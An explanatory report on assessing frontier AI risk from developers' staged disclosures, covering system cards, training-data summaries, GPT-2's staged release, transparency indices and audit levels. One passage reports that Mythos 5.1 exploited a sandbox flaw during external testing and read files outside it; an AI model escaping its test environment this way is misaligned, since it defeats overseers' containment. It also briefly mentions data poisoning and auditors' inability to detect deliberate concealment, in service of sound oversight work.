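# Judging AI model risk from staged disclosure: training data, technical papers and pre-release information

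## What is disclosed about an AI model, when and to whom

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer publishes some information about it, shares some in confidence with governments or outside testers, and keeps the rest private. Disclosure usually happens in stages. A government body may test the model before its public release, the main safety document usually appears on release day, and a full list of the training data may never appear. Anyone judging the model's risk from outside needs to know what kinds of information exist, who gets them and when.

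### From training to release

A large language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (July 2026) compares them to dials that an algorithm turns during training until the system can predict text. The model first learns from an enormous general collection of text (pre-training), and the developer then shapes it with worked examples and rewards for good answers (post-training). According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek pre-trained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), then trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding and merged their skills into one model.

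Developers test a model repeatedly as they build it, using structured tests called evaluations to measure what it can do or tends to do. It matters which version they test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, distinguishes snapshots from different points in training, along with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside evaluators also tested some versions.

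A developer's staff often use a model before anyone else does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal use began on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on April 7.

Release means making a model available to people outside the developer, whether to selected partners, through a paid service or as downloadable weights. A developer can release the same weights in more than one form. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its safeguards block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. A reassuring result for Fable 5.1 may therefore reflect the safeguards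 and reveal little about the underlying model. The September card notes which form each evaluation used.

### The documents

A training-data summary is a public description of the sources and kinds of content a model learned from. EU law now requires one for general-purpose models. Such descriptions vary widely in detail. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, contrasts two by Meta. For its first LLaMA model, Meta gave percentages by source, including 67% from CCNet, a filtered crawl of the web, and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For Llama 2, it mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". Anthropic's April and September cards cover two different models, but readers can't tell the models apart by their training-data descriptions because both cards use the same sentence, which describes a proprietary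 mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

A technical paper is a developer's account of how a model was built and how it performs. The DeepSeek-V4 paper describes the architecture in detail, including its equations, and reports that the larger model needs 27% of its predecessor's computation per token with a million tokens of context. The table of contents shows about nine pages on architecture, less than one on the construction of the training data, and no section on safety testing.

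Developers report that testing in a system card, which describes a model's abilities, risks, safety tests and safeguards. Some developers call theirs a model card. NTIA used "model card" for a single model and "system card" for a system of models working together, but developers do not keep to this distinction. Anthropic's September card is about 210 pages long and covers subjects from biological weapons to the model's honesty. Some of what it reports is unflattering, including that Mythos 5.1, during external testing, exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. Even a long card can omit how a model was built. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which also had a long card.

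### Release, disclosure and access

Release determines who can use a model. Disclosure means giving information about it, and access is the ability to use, test or inspect the model or its training data directly. A developer can vary these independently, so the single scale from "closed" to "open" that people often use is misleading.

Anyone could download Llama 2's weights, but Meta did not identify the sources of its training data. DeepSeek-V4 follows nearly the same pattern. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that "open weight" is not the same as "open source" and that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

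Anthropic published a system card of some 245 pages for Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. It judged the model too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. The public could therefore read about hundreds of test results but could not repeat any of the tests.

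Access to a model can also change while the disclosure about it stays the same. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5 became unavailable and the company later restored it for some US organisations with the government's approval. The software vendor Bike4Mind dates the suspension to June 12, 2026, attributes it to a US export-control directive, and notes that the system card stayed online throughout. A developer cannot withdraw downloadable weights this way once people have copied them.

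Release also does not guarantee that a researcher can use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides access into resources, technical usability and utility (whether a component suits the purpose, for example in its language or documentation). According to its figures, running Llama 3.1 405B, a large downloadable model from Meta, takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. A university group without that money may find it easier to test a closed model through a paid service. Outside evaluators may get access to a model before its release, or to a version without safeguards that the developer never intends to release.

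Disclosure leaves a risk assessor relying on the developer's account, while access lets the assessor check at least part of it. Transparency scores, which grade developers on what they publish, mostly measure disclosure.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The idea of releasing a language model in steps goes back to 2019. On February 14, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would withhold the full model, the training code and the dataset because people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. That month, the digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up. MIT Technology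 Review later noted that the company only started calling its approach a "staged release" in May.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2, lists versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI planned to study each model in use and let the findings inform its decision on the next. Its May update had given the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so even a figure as basic as a model's size may need correcting.

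OpenAI disclosed information about its training data at several levels of detail. In the February announcement, it described the dataset as 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had rated well. It also published a list of the top 1,000 sources and, in May, a portion of the text itself. It did not release the whole dataset in any of the four steps.

A collection of text generated by all four models also came out in May, including text from the two that the public could not yet run. It proved important because anyone who had studied only the public model, and assumed that the largest would behave the same way, would have overestimated how easy the largest model's text was to detect. A simple detector could tell the smallest model's output from human writing with 88% accuracy, but managed only 74% with the largest, where guessing would score 50%.

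Four research partners received the larger GPT-2 models early. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news text, and the average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote in November that the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. Other findings weighed against release. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training on extremist texts could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9%.

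Two more considerations favoured release. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it had less and less benefit. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. That finding deserves less weight than it got, because the company monitored public websites and forums, where unskilled users talk. According to the report, well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers are much harder to observe.

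OpenAI's standard agreement also required partners to send it any manuscript 30 days before submission and to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not appear to risk losing it by reporting something unflattering.

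The term has since broadened. A forum post titled *Staged release* points out that for GPT-2 it meant publishing weaker models before the strongest, but for models that people can reach only through a developer's service, it may mean starting with fewer users or features. Anthropic's practice in 2026 fits the newer sense, because the restricted and general versions have the same weights but different users and safeguards.

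### Solaiman's gradient

Irene Solaiman, the first author of the GPT-2 report, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted five years of systems into six levels:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with Google's image generator Imagen when it was announced.
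- **Gradual or staged:** GPT-2 in 2019.
- **Hosted:** people use the model through an interface on the developer's servers, such as the image generator Midjourney.
- **Cloud or API:** outside software sends queries to the model through a programming interface, as with GPT-3.
- **Downloadable:** the weights are available, but other parts, such as the training data, may not be.
- **Fully open:** data, code and weights are all public, as with GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI.

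More open release makes outside audits easier and control of misuse harder. Staged release can also fail, as when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release began. Access sometimes reveals facts that the developer withheld. Solaiman gives the example of an EleutherAI testing tool that was used to work out the sizes of GPT-3 models through OpenAI's interface.

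The gradient is a good history of how developers released models, but it is less useful for measuring how much an assessor can know. "Staged" is more a way of moving between levels than a level itself (GPT-2 has long been downloadable), and a model's position on the scale does not reliably indicate what its developer has documented. Solaiman separates the model itself from the components that help with risk analysis and those that help others replicate it. Mythos Preview, near the closed end, came with far more published safety testing than DeepSeek-V4, near the open end, but DeepSeek-V4's paper is much more useful to someone trying to build a similar model.

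### Stages and audiences

Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what is in it. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that no single report will serve investors, governments and researchers alike, because they make different decisions. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which drafts disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope.) NTIA likewise expected some information, for example on large training runs, to go to governments in confidence.

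The table below shows typical practice in late 2026 for a model that runs on its developer's servers. The regulators' column varies most because it depends on legal duties in each jurisdiction and on voluntary agreements. Disclosure works somewhat differently for downloadable models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on July 17, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. The Decoder reported that the weights and the technical report had both been released. Customers, evaluators and the public then all had access to the same files.

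| Stage | Public | Business customers | Regulators | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | General safety policies; nothing on the particular model | Same as the public | Notice of very large training runs, where law requires it | Usually nothing |
| **Development** | Usually nothing, apart from occasional research papers | Usually nothing | Early test results, under voluntary agreements | Access to snapshots for a few chosen groups, sometimes without safeguards |
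| **Internal use** | Usually nothing at the time; perhaps an account later in the system card | Usually nothing | Summaries of risk from internal use, where law requires them | Access to a near-final version, for chosen groups |
| **Limited release** | An announcement and sometimes a full system card, but no use of the model | Use for selected partners, under restrictions | The public documents, plus findings from any government testing | Continued access by agreement; the developer's card may summarise their results |
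| **General release** | Use of the model; a system card or technical paper; a training-data summary, where law requires it | Use through an API, with technical documentation and terms of service | The public documents, plus fuller technical files on request, where law requires them | The same service as any customer, or deeper access by agreement |
| **After release** | Corrections to the card, risk reports, reports on misuse | Notices of changed safeguards or withdrawn access | Reports of serious incidents, where law requires them | Repeat tests, for as long as the developer keeps the model available |

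## Matching each risk question to the disclosure that could answer it

OpenAI's list of GPT-2's top 1,000 sources gave readers a rough idea of where the training text came from, but they would have needed some way to search the dataset to check whether it included a particular web page. How detailed a disclosure must be depends on the question, so an assessor should choose the question before opening the documents.

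The work takes four steps:

1. State the risk question narrowly enough that some piece of evidence could answer it.
2. Name the least disclosure that could answer it.
3. Ask whether anyone outside the developer could check the answer, and how.
4. Compare all this with what the developer supplied.

It helps to start with the risk question, because someone who starts from a 200-page system card will tend to ask the questions it answers and may never notice that one crucial number is missing. It also helps to look for the least disclosure that would answer the question. Developers guard their data and methods as trade secrets, so a regulator who demands a whole dataset when a search tool would do risks a long dispute.

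The assessor ends up with an answer that others can check, an answer that relies on the developer's word, or no answer. Recording which is useful because the first two look the same once someone has copied them into a summary.

### Five levels of data disclosure

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They sort disclosures by what the developer hands over. Level 1 is documentation about the data, and Level 2 is access to the data itself, which they include because some policy goals depend on it.

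- Level 1a, dataset information: what the dataset contains and how the developer built it. This covers its size and sources, whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material, and how the developer cleaned and filtered it.
- Level 1b, supply-chain information: how the developer came by the data. This covers when and from whom it collected the material, under what licences or contracts, whether people consented, which vendors took part, and who labelled the data and for what pay.
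- Level 2a, membership access: an outsider submits a document, such as a web page or a book, and learns whether it is in the training data.
- Level 2b, subset access: an outsider sees part of the data, or the instructions for producing part of it, such as the prompts behind some synthetic text.
- Level 2c, full access: an outsider can inspect the entire dataset for one or more parts of training, validation and testing, including data from later substantial changes to the model.

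For GPT-2, OpenAI supplied some of level 1a and a piece of 2b.

A deeper level of disclosure can leave out information that a shallower one provides. According to Shen and colleagues, full access includes levels 1a, 2a and 2b. They are right not to list 1b, because a text file does not show whether its author consented to training or what a labeller earned. An assessor with the full dataset would still have to ask for the contracts.

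The levels also differ in how errors can be detected. Questioning the finished model is a poor test of a level 1a statement, because a model can memorise a passage and never reproduce it. The reliability of membership answers depends on the search used. A search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations, and checking the answers requires the data itself. A developer that discloses samples or full datasets could include text it never used or withhold text it did use. Statistical tests can help detect unused text by comparing the probability the model assigns to it with the probability it assigns to text from outside the training set. Withheld text is much harder to detect, because the tester has to guess what to look for.

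### The specification gap

Many transparency rules require disclosures that cannot show what the rules were meant to reveal, a problem Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. For example, a regulator who wants a general idea of whether a dataset contains personal information needs only levels 1a and 1b, which existing laws cover. A person who wants to know whether their own name is in the dataset needs level 2a, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it.

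California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material. In its statement under the law, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include such material, but a novelist can't tell from this whether their own book was included.

The history of AB 2013 shows how such a gap can arise. Legislators saw training-data disclosure as a way to reduce bias and false outputs and to ease privacy and copyright problems. Industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Amendments then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and let developers give a general range for the number of data points. Shen and colleagues conclude that the disclosures in the final law may not be enough for its original purpose.

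An auditor checking for bias needs a large random sample of a dataset (2b), or all of it (2c), to judge whether it represents the population. But no level of data disclosure shows whether the *model* is biased. A representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can give some examples more weight than others during training and make other choices that change the result. To find out whether the model is biased, the assessor needs test results from the model. Step two of the procedure should catch mistakes such as requesting data to answer a question about the model, before anyone spends months negotiating over access.

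Thin disclosures still have some value. If a developer states that it trained on medical records, a regulator has grounds to ask where the records came from.

### Questions about the model itself

The same steps work for evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards. The table applies them to six questions, and its third column lists weaker statements that an assessor might mistake for an answer.

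| Risk question | Least disclosure that could answer it | A weaker substitute | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon? | Results from a version without safeguards, with a description of the tasks, the effort made to bring out the model's full ability, and a human comparison | "The risk is low" | Specialists rerun the tests, or run their own, on the same version |
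| Did the developer test the model on questions it had trained on? | The share of test questions that appear in the training data, and the method of counting | A high test score | A recount by someone with the training data; failing that, new questions |
| Is the tested version the one shipped? | The exact identity of both versions, and every change between them | "We tested a near-final version" | A comparison of the two versions' outputs |
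| Do the safeguards hold under attack? | Success rates for attacks with safeguards on and off, with the attackers' skill and time | A list of safeguards | Independent attacks on the model as shipped |
| Could someone steal the weights? | The security measures, and the results of outside attempts to defeat them | A security policy | Inspection by an auditor bound to secrecy |
| Is the developer using a more dangerous model internally? | A list of models in internal use, with dates and test results | A system card for the released model | Records of computing use, matched against the declared models |

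The biological-weapon question is deliberately worded narrowly. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a forum post by outside reviewers, explains that Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The company's assessment therefore concentrates on the harder question of whether the model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. Anyone who asked only whether the model can help could mistake a reassuring answer about experts for one about novices. The newest automated test for the expert question that the reviewers knew of came from an earlier model's system card, dated May 28, 2026. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to expand the tests it runs with people.

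*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a fuller checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria in six categories. It was written because outsiders often could not judge the quality of a test from what the developer had published. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against that checklist. It adds that several developers share many more details with chosen organisations, such as national AI safety institutes, so the government may have details that are missing from the public model card.

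Overlap between training and test data matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen without being able to answer new ones. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found usable information about overlap for nine. Developers had released the training data for four of these and had published overlap figures and their method for the other five. Outsiders could not measure overlap for the other 21 models because they did not have the training data.

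Even a direct statement about training data can be wrong. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, Anthropic stated that it had trained only on the public *training* questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. In a correction dated November 24, Anthropic explained that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture that included the public *test* questions. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on. Someone with only the original card could not have found the error. The semi-private set was a much better safeguard than the statement about training, because it was useful even if the developer's records were wrong.

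It is hard to tell from outside whether a company tested the same version of a model that it shipped. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", a copy of the model saved shortly before release. That disclosure is useful, but a reader still needs to know what changed afterwards. The company also adds fixed safety instructions and input filters when it serves the model to outside software, so a reader would need to compare these as well as the weights.

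*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines whether an outside auditor can tell, from the answers alone, if a service is running the model it advertises. The auditor tests statistically whether the answers follow that model's probability distribution. This is difficult because honest services use different settings, which also change the answers.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way round this. The auditor sends 200 prompts, then runs a copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer would be coming from that model. A single adjustment to the whole batch corrects for ordinary settings. The auditor then counts the answers that remain more than three standard deviations too surprising, and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest service would produce. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest services. When a substitute model answered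 a tenth of the requests, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It never caught the substitute in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

That failure matters for risk assessment because a near-final checkpoint is presumably even more similar to the final model than one release is to the next. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so only someone with privileged access can run the check on a closed model.

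In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for what auditors can establish, with less taken on trust at each higher level. At the lowest, auditors test versions of a model through an interface for a few weeks to a few months, for roughly $300,000 to $600,000. They can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, but would miss those that take sophisticated elicitation and could not detect deliberate concealment. At the next level, for $1 million or more, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. This can expose a developer that reported only its favourable results.

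The table's last question, about hidden internal models, needs more than that. According to Brundage and colleagues, second-level auditors would still miss undisclosed training runs, and only the third level, with continuous monitoring and detailed accounts of computing use, would reveal major ones. In January 2026 they judged that level not yet feasible, so an assessor will usually have to rely on what the developer says.

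### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The four steps address one question at a time, whereas a transparency index adds up what a developer publishes across many subjects. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities since 2023, scores developers from 0 to 100. ("Foundation model" means roughly the same as general-purpose model.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point or nothing. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release; and 36 concern its use, such as usage policies and monitoring.

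The team assessed each company on its flagship model. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and resolved the remaining 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could clarify or add to its disclosures, which raised the average score by 9.71 points.

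The criteria for a point can be quite specific. For several kinds of data, a developer must name its five largest sources, and a test counts as reproducible only if its code and prompts are public. Some points are easier to earn. A developer that does not know its energy use because a cloud provider holds the figures can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. That may be fair, but the assessor still has no energy figure.

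The 2025 edition also introduced 55 new indicators and left only nine unchanged, so the fall in the average score from 58 to about 41 can't be attributed to growing secrecy alone.

### Why a transparency score is not a risk estimate

In an invented example, Model A's developer publishes its data sources, computing costs, weights and test code. It also reports, with prompts anyone can rerun, that the model gives effective help with dangerous pathogens and that most attacks defeat its safeguards. The developer earns 34 points for resources, 27 for the model and 29 for use, for a total of 90. Model B is a small model that writes product descriptions and fails even easy biology tests. Its developer publishes terms of use, a change log, a usage policy and little else, and earns 0, 5 and 9 points in the same categories, for a total of 14. Model A is far more dangerous, and the evidence comes from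 the same disclosures that earned its developer points.

The score is a sum, d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀₀, in which each d is 1 if the developer published the required information and 0 if it did not. Publishing a test result therefore adds the same amount whatever the result shows. Model A would still score 90 if its developer repaired the safeguards and published the new results, and Model B would still score 14 if its developer replaced it with a model as capable as A and published nothing new. Estimating risk requires the results themselves, along with who can use the model and what harm they could do.

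OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, reports that the model reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Publishing this is good transparency practice, but the result is also a reason to examine very closely the safeguards that OpenAI says it strengthened.

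Different weights would help only a little. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives 60% of its score to three categories (safety evaluation, critical risks and model data), so a missing safety test lowers the total more than a missing energy figure. That makes the total a better guide to gaps in safety reporting, but Model A would still score very well.

A low score does indicate uncertainty. Model B is harmless in this example only by assumption. In practice, an outsider with that little information could rule out few risks.

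### What the scores are good for

Supporters of the Index can fairly reply that they built it for another purpose. In *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Stanford HAI's article on the 2023 launch, Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, hoped the scores would motivate companies to disclose more and guide policymakers towards effective regulation.

There is evidence for both. When the team asked companies to submit reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues also credit the 2025 edition with prompting some companies to describe how they protect their weights from theft, which earlier researchers had found most companies did not discuss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used the 2024 scores to identify gaps. Companies averaged 32% on data sources, 47% on risks and 31% on measures to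 reduce those risks.

The pressure has limits, though. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 were willing to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the team compiled. They may well be more open, but they could also supply facts that no outsider could have found, so part of the difference reflects the effort they put into the Index.

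Shen and colleagues object that the Index leaves unclear what each indicator is meant to achieve, such as protecting privacy or copyright. Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both papers, so this is partly self-criticism. An assessor can avoid the problem by ignoring the total score and looking up the indicators relevant to the question at hand. For example, "train-test overlap" is the relevant indicator for whether a developer tested its model on its training data. No company earned that point in 2025, including IBM, which scored 95 overall.

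## What developers leave out and what an omission tells the assessor

All 13 companies in the 2025 Index left out train-test overlap, so an assessor can learn almost nothing about any one of them from that omission. An assessor can learn more when a company drops a figure it published a year earlier. To interpret an omission, the assessor needs to know how common it is and what innocent reasons a developer might have for it.

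### What the 2025 Index found missing

The average score in the 2025 Index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95. Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, scored 72 and 66, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about the resources behind a model, averaging 9.2 out of 34 points. Midjourney and the French developer Mistral scored zero in this area, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three.

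| Subject | Average share of points | What companies published or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies earned nothing; five gave the size of their data |
| Usage | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its model |
| Computing | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the total for the final training run |
| Impact | 29% | Most companies left out facts such as their largest government contracts |
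| How the developer acquired data | 31% | Only IBM named its sources of licensed data |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release |
| Safeguards | 37% | Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards work |
| Abilities | 40% | Twelve companies published test results, but only two gave the code and prompts needed to repeat them |
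| Release | 69% | Every company published its terms of use and a change log |

Twelve companies published ability tests, but only four published timely risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good ability scores attract customers, while published risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Several laws use training computation to decide which models need closer oversight, yet developers disclosed least about it for the models that outsiders estimate used the most.

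Sometimes a developer has disclosed a fact and the assessor has missed it. For the six reports that the Index team compiled itself, its AI agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on an average of eight. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators in response to their draft scores. An assessor who can't find a fact should therefore ask the developer where it is before recording it as withheld.

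### Whether developers disclose less than they used to

The fall from 58 in 2024 is hard to interpret because the questions changed and, as Stanford CRFM notes, the team made several indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published the same paper in a journal during 2026, so a 2026 citation of it refers to the 2025 scores.

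The comparison is clearer for the nine companies that the Index scored in both years. Seven of them lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while Writer rose from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95. New questions account for part of the change even among these companies. Mistral's assessed model also changed from downloadable to closed, which by itself lowers a score.

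Individual facts are better evidence. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had earlier reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours without the number of chips.

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) avoided the problem of changing questions by applying one fixed set of criteria to disclosures about pre-training. The 41 models or groups of models it scored averaged 8.9 points out of 24. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's score held at 6 for three entries, then dropped to 5, 4 and 3. A split of 11 to 6 is weak evidence of a general decline, since 17 coin tosses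 would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time, but it does count against assuming that developers disclose more with each release.

An average also depends on what the scorers ask. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements, and the average was 64% of the maximum. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models earned 31 out of 42 points, or 74%. In the Index, OpenAI earned 35 out of 100 for a different model, o3. Neither figure is wrong, but each on its own would give a reader a very different impression of the company.

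### Late, thin and missing documents

OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-4, published in March 2023, is an early example of a developer openly declining to describe how it built a major model. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute and how its dataset was constructed. It did publish a system card, and many developers now likewise release fairly detailed safety documents but very little about how they built the model.

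Developers sometimes publish safety documents after they release a model. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) records that GPT-4o became available on May 14, 2024 and that OpenAI published its system card on August 8. For those 86 days, people could use the model but could not read its main safety document. Publishing on release day was possible, since Anthropic had done so with the Claude 3 card that March and OpenAI did so with the o1-preview card in September.

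The delay broke no deadline in OpenAI's safety framework, because the framework set none. OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. Pistillo and Stix found that none of the voluntary frameworks they reviewed, including that one, required developers to share the information before release. Before calling a document late, an assessor should find out what the developer promised and by when.

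When a card comes out late, the developer may have finished its tests before release and taken three months to write them up, or it may have tested a model that the public was already using. The second possibility is much more serious, so an assessor should look in the card for the dates of the tests as well as the date of publication.

In one of the best-known cases from 2025, Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). In another, Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4.

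Leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety information about their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch, and found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and the count gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models.

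Later documents can also cover one subject in less detail while covering others in more. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage rules, with warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. Wan and colleagues found much less on enforcement in the o3 card. Page counts do not reveal such gaps. For example, Anthropic's two cards of more than 200 pages share one stock sentence on training data.

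For the large American developers, the harder problem in 2026 is noticing what is absent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week at the start of September. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, note that developers often test different things, and that even when they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. If a card has no result for a biology test, a reader can't easily tell whether the developer ran a different test, ran none, or ran that test and disliked the score. The developer's previous card is often a better comparison than a rival's, because a test that appeared there but is missing from the new card needs an explanation.

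### The reasons for withholding

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects companies' 2025 Index reports, in which they explained some of their omissions. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that it withheld proprietary information to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google sometimes gave a reason specific to the item, which is more useful because an outsider can test it.

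Competition is a good reason for withholding some facts. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, could help rivals work out its methods. IBM and Writer published every computing figure the Index asked for, but this only partly answers Google's argument. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so it probably had fewer valuable secrets to lose than a company at the frontier. Competition is a much weaker reason for withholding a safety result. A rival can't build a better model by learning how often attackers defeated another developer's safeguards. It could quote the figure in its advertising, which would embarrass the developer but wouldn't reveal a trade secret.

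Google also cited security. Someone who knows which websites a developer collects text from could plant material there to change how the next model behaves, an attack known as data poisoning. This risk supports withholding a list of small, easily edited sites, but it does little to justify withholding the dataset's total size or the share of each language, which give an attacker no target. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosure at that level of detail reduces security little or not at all, and the behaviour of Google and Anthropic suggests they agree.

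Some test material could help a person do harm. Pistillo and Stix cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that being more open about evaluations can create hazards in high-risk fields. They also describe Anthropic's policy at the time, under which a small group of staff would see a minimally redacted report on a model's dangerous abilities, other staff would see a summary without the most sensitive material, and the public would get key findings at release. The laboratory protocols in a biology test may well need such restrictions, but the details an assessor most needs usually don't: the number of tasks, the scores, the comparison with human experts and the effort spent on elicitation.

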